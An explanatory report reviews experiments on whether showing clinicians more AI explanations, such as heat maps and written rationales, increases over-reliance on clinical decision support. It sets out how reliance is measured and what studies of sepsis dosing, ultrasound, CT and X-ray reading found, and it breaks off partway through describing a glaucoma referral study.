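# Does adding more explanations make clinicians over-rely on AI?

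## What clinical AI shows its users, and why more explanation might mean more deference

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a risk score. Much of this advice now comes from machine-learning models, and the software often displays an explanation meant to show why the model gave it. For example, a doctor reading a chest X-ray might see the AI's finding, "Pneumonia", with two explanations. One is a heat map over the image, with its warmest colours at the base of one lung. The other is a sentence, worded as a radiologist might dictate it, that describes an opacity in that region as consistent with infection. The doctor still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

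The few experiments that compare one explanation with two do not show that the number alone makes clinicians over-rely on AI, that is, follow its advice when it is wrong. The kind of explanation seems to matter more. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students in roughly the position described above. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation did worse than those who saw only a heat map and those who saw both. Across all cases, there was no significant difference between showing no explanation, one or two. A single experiment can't settle the matter, but this one is a counterexample to the rule that more explanations mean more deference.

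### The explanation methods

The most common explanation method in medical imaging is the saliency map, which is the heat map in the example. A widely used technique called Grad-CAM works backwards from the predicted finding to the last convolutional layer of the neural network to estimate which regions of the image contributed most to the prediction. The resulting map is coarse and doesn't show what the model detected in those regions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that a saliency map gives the "where" and not the "what". A warm-coloured patch at the base of a lung could indicate pneumonia, fluid or a partly collapsed lung.

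Saliency maps can be unreliable even at showing where a lesion is. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, a news report on a 2022 study, describes saliency tools that consistently did worse than radiologists at spotting lesions on X-rays, at a time when some practices already used the maps for quality assurance. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography test that checked whether a map's hottest point fell inside the lesion that experts had marked. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, and two related techniques scored lower.

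Feature attribution does a similar job for models that work with ages, laboratory values and other separate inputs, by scoring how far each input moved the prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, uses an approach from cooperative game theory to estimate an input's influence across many combinations of inputs and assign it a fair share of the result. The scores don't measure causation, and *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review of the arguments about explainability in decision support, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the model for a cause in the patient. For example, a high score for a blood lactate value means that lactate moved the prediction, but it doesn't show whether lowering lactate would help the patient.

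Other systems explain by example. They retrieve similar past cases or compare parts of the new image with prototypes, representative image parts learned in training. Nicolson and colleagues used a prototype model to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound, and its explanations amount to "this looks like a 30-week foetus". Clinicians reason this way themselves, so the format is easy to read. But the display doesn't show whether the reference cases resemble the clinic's own patients.

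A written explanation is a rationale in ordinary language. It can include a finding's location, size and severity, as well as alternatives, so it can make more claims than a heat map, whether true or false. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, note that fluent output can omit critical alternatives or convey unjustified certainty. The explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

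Finally, clinical AI often displays a confidence score, such as "82% likelihood of malignancy", alongside its explanations. The score isn't strictly an explanation, because it gives no reason for the advice. It reports the probability the model assigns to an answer, but not how far clinicians should rely on that answer, because a model can assign a high probability to a mistake. Estimating reliability requires a further step, such as running the same image through the network many times, with different parts of the network switched off each time, and measuring how much the answers vary.

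### Correct explanations and faithful ones

The quality of an explanation can have little to do with whether the advice is right. Kayser and colleagues define "explanation correctness" as how true an explanation's clinical content is, and they asked three radiologists to rate it on a seven-point scale. The AI may be right about pneumonia but give an explanation that places it in the wrong lung, or be wrong about pneumonia but give an explanation that describes a real opacity.

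Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Durak and colleagues give the example of models that seemed to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) but relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map centred on the drain would be faithful and would show the doctor that the model was relying on the wrong feature, while one centred on the collapsed lung would look more sensible but be misleading.

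This second kind of failure is hard to catch because an unfaithful map can look just as plausible as a faithful one. Durak and colleagues describe a well-known test in which researchers progressively randomised a model's learned parameters, in effect erasing what it had learned. Several popular saliency methods still produced similar heat maps, apparently because the maps followed edges and textures in the image. A doctor can at least partly check whether an explanation is correct by looking at the X-ray, but she has no comparable way to check whether it is faithful.

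### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude towards the AI, from reliance, a behaviour: how far the AI's advice changes or determines what the clinician decides. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Nicolson and colleagues add that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. A doctor may think poorly of a tool and still accept its answer at night when there is nobody else to ask.

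It is easy to confuse perceived trust with warranted reliance. In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, a reply to a letter about their study of an "empathic" decision support system, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree with their critics that the two differ. Their study compared ways of delivering an explanation but did not test whether clinicians relied on the system appropriately. This gap is common in the literature. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together.

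Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, or when the clinician alone would have done better. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, or that is better than the clinician's own judgement. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

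The "or" in these definitions matters for estimates, which are rarely exactly right. Suppose a model's estimate of a pregnancy's age is off by nine days and the sonographer's is off by 23. Under the comparative definition that Nicolson and colleagues use, she relies appropriately if she follows the model, because its estimate is wrong but closer than hers. For a yes-or-no finding like pneumonia, it is enough to check whether the model is right. Researchers have several formulas for measuring reliance under either definition.

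In the 2026 scoping review, wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that looked at it, so over-reliance is a real problem. But under-reliance is also harmful, and a display that made doctors suspicious of all the AI's advice would reduce over-reliance while leading them to reject good advice.

### Three things that "adding an explanation" can mean

In the simplest sense, "more explanations" means adding a second explanation method for the same advice, such as a written explanation alongside the heat map in the pneumonia case. Comparing this combined explanation with a single one gives the most direct evidence on whether the number of explanations matters.

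Adding explanations can also mean giving more detail. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer detection, compares clinicians' results across different levels of explainability. This kind of design tests how much detail to show, but it doesn't necessarily test whether two separate reasons persuade clinicians more than one.

The added explanation may also come from a second method, which can contradict the first. Some disagreement is normal because explanation methods define importance differently, but Durak and colleagues describe a more worrying case in which one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the image. They advise clinicians to treat such a conflict as a reason for further evaluation and to judge the case independently. They warn against choosing the explanation that fits one's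 clinical intuition, because that confirms what the doctor already believed instead of checking the model.

The clearest test of whether people use such conflicts comes from outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the overall advice more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change decisions. Car buyers aren't clinicians, and a conclusion from one data source isn't quite an explanation, but the result gives reason to doubt that people will make good use of a contradiction just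 because they can see it.

Most experiments in this field vary the kind of explanation, not the number. A study that adds a written explanation to a heat map changes both, so either could be responsible for a change in how much clinicians rely on the AI. A clean test of number would have to keep the kind fixed, for instance by comparing one heat map with two.

### Two expectations about more explanation

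One hope is that explanations help clinicians catch errors. For example, a heat map that highlights a chest drain can reveal that a model reached the right answer for the wrong reason, which accuracy figures alone would not show. By this reasoning, a second explanation should help further because it gives the doctor another chance to spot a mistake. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends the usefulness of explanations in clinical work while granting that some of the criticisms are valid. There is also some experimental evidence that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 scoping review, describes a study that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, in which clinicians who had explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

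Regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to show users information about their AI systems, but leaves them a good deal of freedom over what to show and how much. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. According to Durak and colleagues, that requirement now takes effect in August 2028 for AI built into medical devices, and the Act's individual right to an explanation of a decision does not extend to such devices.

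Sceptics expect an explanation to make any advice look better founded, whether or not it is. The best-known statement of this view in medicine is a 2021 critique by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They doubted that current methods could justify trust in an individual prediction, and they recommended thorough validation of the model as "a more direct means" to the goals people hope explanations will serve. Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they described what users get from an after-the-fact rationale as "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

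Both critiques came before written explanations from large language models were common in medicine, and this newer format strengthens the concern. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that step-by-step text resembles human reasoning closely enough for users to defer to the system as an authority. They also cite earlier work suggesting that an apparent explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they say that such text does not necessarily increase deference.

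Clinicians seem to hold both expectations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 survey of 57 people working in acute care, 79% said that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and 79% were concerned about over-reliance. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) take an intermediate position. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, they reviewed the arguments on each side and found a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but no equally strong case against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

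The disagreement is about what a clinician does with an explanation. If she checks it against the X-ray, a second explanation gives her another chance to find a mistake, so she should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less. If she takes it as a sign that the system is reliable, she should follow both more often. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because a doctor who follows a mostly correct AI more often will usually score better even if she has stopped checking it. Researchers therefore have to include wrong advice in an experiment and count the responses to it separately.

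## How over-reliance is measured

In an invented example, clinicians read 100 cases with an AI that gives a yes-or-no answer on each. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. With one explanation on the screen, the clinicians follow its advice in 64 of the 80 cases where it is right and 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. Researchers have several ways of turning these separate counts into a measure of reliance. The choice matters because some measures give the same result for a display that helps clinicians and one that misleads them.

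### Agreement and over-reliance rates

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

Agreement rate = decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

In the example, the agreement rate is 72 out of 100, or 72%. Researchers can calculate it without knowing the correct answer to any case, which is convenient but limits its use. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work through ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven of them. Two people who each follow seven pieces of its advice have the same agreement rate, 70%, but their accuracy can differ widely. One might follow the seven correct pieces of advice, reject the three wrong ones and score 100%. The other could follow all three wrong ones and only four of the correct ones, and score 40%.

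The over-reliance rate covers only the wrong advice:

Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice shown

In this example, the over-reliance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. It should be reported with the under-reliance rate, which is the share of right advice that was rejected (here 16 out of 80, or 20%), because a clinician who rejected all advice would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

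Papers use different denominators to calculate over-reliance rates. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues report that participants who saw only the AI's overall advice followed wrong advice in 14.1% of all trials. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so these participants followed about 56% of the wrong advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" in a second sense, to mean agreeing with the AI more often than it is correct. By that standard, the clinicians in the example under-rely, because they agreed with the AI 72% of the time and it was correct 80% of the time, even though they accepted two in five of its mistakes.

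### What the clinician would have decided alone

A clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, consider this the main problem with measuring reliance from a single decision made with the AI's help.

Over-reliance rates can include many wrong answers that people would have given without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets, four of them medical, and looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it. A second person who had not seen the advice still gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. If that person had seen the advice first, those answers would have counted as over-reliance.

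The usual remedy is to ask for a decision, show the advice, and then ask again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two decisions to calculate a pair of rates:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

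If the clinicians' first answers were right in all 20 cases with wrong advice, the AI changed their minds in eight, and relative self-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If they had already got six of those cases wrong before seeing the advice, the AI changed their minds in only two, and relative self-reliance is 12 out of 14, or 86%. The over-reliance rate is 40% either way.

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people switched to the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and contradicted them, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. On average they stuck with their own answers too often, which caused more errors than it prevented because the AI was usually right.

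Both rates leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice already match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance from the final answer in these cases. Some of them matter a great deal in a hospital, though. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia, the AI wrongly agrees, and a fluent written explanation persuades her not to order another test. Neither rate includes that mistake. Casolin and colleagues describe an alternative scheme, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, that labels such cases "detrimental reliance", but the label doesn't establish that the AI made any difference.

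Asking for a first decision also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may become anchored to the answer they just gave. In Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, participants saw the advice together with the image. This is closer to how a doctor would use the software, but without a first decision, researchers cannot calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two rates.

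Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported an over-reliance rate, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so researchers have less experience using these measures with experts.

### Measures for numerical estimates

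When the advice is a number, such as the age of a pregnancy in days, a clinician can follow it partway. Weight of advice measures how far she moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees a model estimate of 220 and settles on 210. She has moved 10 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she didn't move, and 1 means she adopted the model's estimate. Negative values mean she moved away from it, and values above 1 mean she moved past it.

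The formula can give misleading results when the sonographer's first estimate is close to the model's. If she first says 200, the model says 202 and she ends on 206, her weight of advice is 3, which looks like extreme deference even though she may simply have reconsidered. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the first estimate was within a week of the model's. Averages can also mislead, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it. The formula also doesn't include the correct answer, so weight of advice measures reliance but not whether it was appropriate.

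Nicolson and colleagues' comparative definition brings the correct answer in. It uses two comparisons:

The clinician relied on the model if |final estimate − advice| < |initial estimate − advice|

The model was better if |advice − truth| < |initial estimate − truth|

Relying on the model when it was no better than the clinician is over-reliance, and not relying on it when it was better is under-reliance. Any other response is appropriate reliance. The same response to the same advice can therefore be over-reliance in an expert and appropriate in a beginner, which seems right.

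But the definition depends on the direction of the clinician's move, not its size, so a shift of one day counts as much as adopting the model's estimate outright. It can also classify a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the sonographer first estimates 195, the model estimates 208, and she then moves to 201. This counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than her first one, yet her own error fell from five days to one. Nicolson and colleagues state that they are judging whether the move was justified, not whether the estimate improved. Their participants also made the two estimates at least a day apart, so some of the movement may be normal variation between readings.

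### When the same rise in agreement has opposite meanings

The table shows three ways that adding a second explanation to the 100 cases could raise agreement from 72% to 76%.

| Display | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Accuracy | Over-reliance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 64 | 8 | 72% | 76% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
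| Two explanations, outcome A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Two explanations, outcome B | 64 | 12 | 76% | 72% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Two explanations, outcome C | 67 | 9 | 76% | 78% | 45% | 1.11 | −0.43 |

In outcome A, the second explanation helps the clinicians recognise both good and bad advice, whereas in outcome B, all of the extra agreement is with wrong advice. Readers could not distinguish these outcomes if a study reported only agreement.

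The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a framework for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here "yes" means following the advice. Let H be the share of right advice that clinicians follow and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A higher d′ means clinicians are better at telling right advice from wrong. A lower c means they are more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

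In outcome A, discrimination (d′) nearly doubles and willingness to agree (c) hardly changes. In outcome B, discrimination falls by almost half and the clinicians also become more willing to agree. Outcome C is as close to a change in willingness alone as whole numbers allow. The clinicians are no better at spotting mistakes, but they agree more often, and their accuracy rises by two points while their over-reliance rate rises by five.

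Outcome C is the easiest to misread, because a paper could truthfully report it as an improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula for people who can't tell right advice from wrong at all:

Expected accuracy = agreement × AI accuracy + (1 − agreement) × (1 − AI accuracy)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, every extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy. In a related result from practice, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that overall accuracy was similar across AI designs, but designs that made recommendations led people to require less evidence before saying yes, and expertise did not prevent this.

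Greater willingness to follow advice isn't always bad. Berger and colleagues conclude from their signal detection model that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also follow advice too rarely. If clinicians reject a lot of good advice, outcome C might be worth having, depending on what each kind of mistake does to patients. Following the extra wrong advice would still be over-reliance.

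### Isolating the effect of a second explanation

To find out what a second explanation adds, researchers need a two-by-two design with four displays: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with text, and advice with both. They also need to test each display with both right and wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues' experiment has these four displays.

Suppose clinicians follow 30% of wrong advice with no explanation, 35% with the map and 50% with the text. The design then allows a calculation called the interaction:

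Interaction = (both − map alone) − (text alone − no explanation)

The interaction is the effect of adding text when the map is already there, minus its effect when there is no map. If clinicians follow 55% of wrong advice when they see both explanations, the text adds 20 points in either case, so the interaction is 20 − 20 = 0. If they follow 70%, the text adds 35 points when the map is there. The interaction is then 35 − 20 = +15, and the two explanations together are more persuasive than their separate effects would predict. If they follow 40%, the text adds only 5 points when the map is there. The interaction is then 5 − 20 = −15, and the map offsets much of the text's effect.

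The interaction alone doesn't show whether a second explanation causes over-reliance. With an interaction of zero, adding text to the map still raises over-reliance from 35% to 55%. With an interaction of −15, the effect depends on which explanation was there first. Adding text to the map raises over-reliance from 35% to 40%, while adding the map to text lowers it from 50% to 40%. A study therefore needs to report how the combined display compares with each single explanation, as well as the interaction.

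Repeating the calculation for right advice shows whether any change is selective. If the combination makes clinicians follow right and wrong advice more often, and about equally so, they are probably just more willing to agree. If the effects differ, it may have changed how well they tell right advice from wrong. Statisticians test for this difference with a three-way interaction between text, map and the correctness of the advice.

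The used-car experiment has this structure because Mishra and colleagues varied both whether participants saw a written explanation and whether they saw the AI's separate conclusions. Participants who saw neither followed 67.8% of right advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. Those who saw both followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The formulas above give a d′ of about 0.31 without the additions and 0.38 with them, while c falls from about −0.31 to −0.56. This is very close to outcome C, and accuracy rose here too, from 61.8% to 66.9%.

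Mishra and colleagues estimated the interaction between the two additions as an odds ratio of 1.08, where 1 means no interaction. The 95% confidence interval, 0.81 to 1.44, is too wide to tell whether the additions reinforced each other or partly cancelled out.

### The problem of few wrong cases

Over-reliance can only occur when the advice is wrong, and most experiments contain little wrong advice. Kayser and colleagues showed each participant 20 cases per display with an AI that was right 70% of the time, so the advice was wrong in about six. If a doctor's true over-reliance rate is 40%, an estimate from six cases has a standard error of 20 percentage points, and one different answer changes the estimate by about 17 points. Relative self-reliance is even less stable because it counts only the wrong-advice cases in which the doctor's first answer was right. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment,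 each participant received wrong advice only four times.

Small numbers also cause problems for d′. If a doctor follows none of six wrong pieces of advice, F is zero and d′ becomes infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which studies whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. With this correction, zero out of six becomes 7% and zero out of 20 becomes 2%. Two doctors who never followed wrong advice would get different scores only because one saw more cases.

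Pooling participants helps, but less than the total number of responses suggests, because many of the responses are to the same few cases. In Kayser and colleagues' study, 85 participants gave roughly 500 responses to wrong advice per display, but the AI was wrong on only about 24 of the 80 images. If a few of those images were unusually deceptive, recruiting more doctors would not correct the resulting bias. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied considerably between listings but hardly at all between participants, which suggests that adding distinct wrong cases can matter more than adding people.

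The shortage makes it easy to miss a rise in over-reliance. When Mishra and colleagues compared all four displays, they found a clear difference in responses to right advice (p = 0.0008) but no clear difference in responses to wrong advice (p = 0.218). When they pooled the displays into two larger groups, with and without the separate conclusions, they found that showing those conclusions reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Interactions are even harder to detect. The experiment could reliably detect a 3.7-point difference in accuracy between the two larger groups, but an interaction has twice the standard error, so it would have had to be about 7.4 points to be detected as reliably.

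Researchers can show participants wrong advice more often than the model would normally give it. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but its advice was wrong in half of the 16 cases they used. Participants may notice the mistakes, though, and become warier than they would be in a clinic, where mistakes are rarer. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly accurate systems and under-rely on less accurate ones. Kayser and colleagues chose 70% accuracy to get enough mistakes to study without making the AI look too unreliable.

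### Why trust questionnaires can't replace behaviour

Trust questionnaires don't require many cases where the AI is wrong, because they don't measure over-reliance. They typically give one score for the whole system. The clinicians in outcomes A and B agreed with the AI equally often, so they might well report equal trust in it, even though one group accepted 4 mistakes and the other accepted 12. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that people can express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them.

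Self-reported reliance is a weak guide even to how often people agree with an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-report therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, and agreement doesn't isolate over-reliance because it includes following correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

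Questionnaires can still help explain why people behaved as they did, but the answers need to be compared with measured behaviour. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the sonographers who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates improved. Earlier work on prescribing, cited in the same paper, found no link between how useful doctors thought an explanation was and how much it influenced them.

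## What a first explanation does to clinicians' reliance

In several experiments, an AI's advice changed clinicians' decisions a good deal, but adding an explanation changed them little further on average. Some clinicians, however, followed the AI much more with an explanation, and others much less. Studies that looked separately at wrong advice had conflicting results on whether an explanation makes it more persuasive.

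### The advice usually matters more than the explanation

Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors choose widely different doses, which leaves plenty of room for advice to influence them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients shown on a computer. This is the prescribing study in which the doctors' opinions of the explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them.

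After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients from a pool of 24. For some patients, the doctor saw only clinical data. For others, the doctor also saw the doses that earlier doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions directly.

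The AI's suggestion clearly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who saw only the suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw only the clinical data. For doctors who also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation.

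These shifts don't measure over-reliance. There is no agreed correct dose for such patients, so we can't tell how often the AI's advice was wrong. The researchers also counted a change in either direction as a shift, so the figures show how much the doctors' prescriptions changed but not whether they moved towards the AI's dose.

The AI assigned each patient to one of 750 groups and suggested doses for that group. The explanation listed the five features that contributed most to the assignment, and several doctors commented that these didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues say the list may have been too basic to persuade anyone, but also that the advice alone may already have persuaded most of the doctors who were open to it. If it had, a second explanation would also add nothing, but if the list was merely unconvincing, a better explanation could still change the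 doctors' decisions.

Nicolson and colleagues found a similar pattern with pregnancy scans. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the foetal head, first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with its explanations as well. Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not statistically significant.

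The clinicians' reliance on the model followed the same pattern. The model's suggested range was usually about two weeks wide. The share of their estimates that fell within it doubled from 35% to 70% when they saw the model's answer, then rose only to 73% when they also saw the explanations. With the explanations, mean weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant.

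A study of ten people can easily miss a modest effect. The individual changes in error that Nicolson and colleagues published give a 95% confidence interval from an average improvement of about 4.5 days to an average worsening of about 1.7 days. The clinicians also completed the stages in a fixed order, so they had more practice by the time they saw the explanations.

The task was also unfamiliar. Sonographers normally measure the foetal head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye. The model's mean error of 9.4 days was far smaller than theirs, so following it more closely would usually have been sensible. In the final stage, under-reliance was significantly more common than over-reliance.

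The study doesn't quite test a single explanation method, either. The display combined heat maps with matching parts of earlier scans, which might strictly count as two methods, although both explained the AI's output by the scan's resemblance to earlier ones.

### Opposite reactions to the same explanation

Six of the ten participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study became more accurate with the explanations, and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

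One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and on 98% afterwards. This person reported that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. They wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations could not have increased their reliance. Agreement rose by about five percentage points on average across these four people, but that average doesn't describe any individual's change.

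Nicolson and colleagues looked at whether characteristics such as age, experience and attitudes to AI predicted who benefited from explanations. Nothing they recorded before the final stage predicted this, so a hospital would have had no way to decide in advance who should see explanations. With only ten participants, though, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

An accurate model's explanations may put clinicians off because its reasons differ from their own. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another couldn't understand why some explanations related to completely different stages of pregnancy. If this lowered their reliance, they were rejecting good advice because the explanations seemed wrong to them.

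Participants' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model in practice also fell during the study, from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. This was one of several statements they rated, and their stated trust did not change significantly between the last two stages.

### When the advice is right

Some of the better results for explanations are in helping clinicians accept good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 readers to look for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Each person read 50 cases over three separate sessions, seeing every case once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan.

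*The Lancet Digital Health* published the work in 2026. In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a blog post about the published version, Yesil (2026) reports that the sample was 50 radiologists and 75 novices and that 20% of the advice was wrong. The novices were medical trainees and doctors from other specialties.

Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice hurt readers' performance more than following incorrect advice did. Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were highly uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

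Under-reliance may have done more harm partly because the AI gave more right advice than wrong. If an AI is wrong in 20% of 50 cases, a reader who rejects a quarter of its 40 right answers makes ten mistakes, as many as she would make by following all ten wrong ones. If the AI were right only half the time, rejecting a quarter of its right answers would cause about six mistakes, while following all its wrong ones would cause 25. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a less accurate system. Counting mistakes also gives a missed bleed and a false alarm the same weight, although they usually aren't equally bad.

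The effect of the annotations alone is harder to determine. According to Yesil, readers' odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28), but this comparison combines the effects of the advice and the annotations.

The reduction in under-reliance is better evidence about the annotations because it concerns what they added to the AI's answer. But Gaube and colleagues do not claim in their abstract that annotations also reduced over-reliance, so the readers may simply have become more willing to follow any advice.

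Correct advice with annotations didn't make reading significantly faster than working without AI. Yesil attributes this to the effort of verifying the marked features. That would be encouraging, because explanations are supposed to prompt checking, but we can't tell from reading time alone whether readers checked the annotations or just looked at them.

An earlier experiment suggests that the benefit depends on expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), doctors were given chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, sometimes with annotations on the image. The sample was 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists, according to the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues,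 2024). With annotations, the doctors in internal or emergency medicine made more accurate diagnoses (p = 0.042), but the radiologists did not improve significantly (p = 0.12).

The radiologists had less to gain because they already did well on most of the images. The annotations seemed to help them too on one unusually difficult X-ray, which fits the larger gains on difficult CT scans. The benefit may depend on whether a clinician needs help with a particular image, and specialists need it less often.

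All the advice in the X-ray experiment was correct. The result is good evidence that annotations can help non-specialists use correct advice, but it can't show whether the same doctors would have noticed if the advice had been wrong.

Annotations of this kind are also limited to marking findings, so they may give little help to a clinician who suspects a problem where the AI correctly finds none. One of the X-rays was normal and had nothing to annotate, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

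### When the advice is wrong

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and can cause irreversible loss of sight before the patient notices symptoms. Optometrists therefore have to decide which patients should see a specialist, and how soon. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Breininger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could help 87 optometrists choose between referral within three months, within three to 12 months, or not for now. The researchers judged the optometrists' answers by whether and when each patient had needed surgery.

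Each optometrist saw 20 cases, five under each of four displays. One display had no AI, and another showed only the AI's recommendation. The other two added an explanation to the recommendation, either a list of the three most important features or a scorecard with the points for each feature and the total that led to the recommendation. One recommendation was wrong in every set of five cases with AI.

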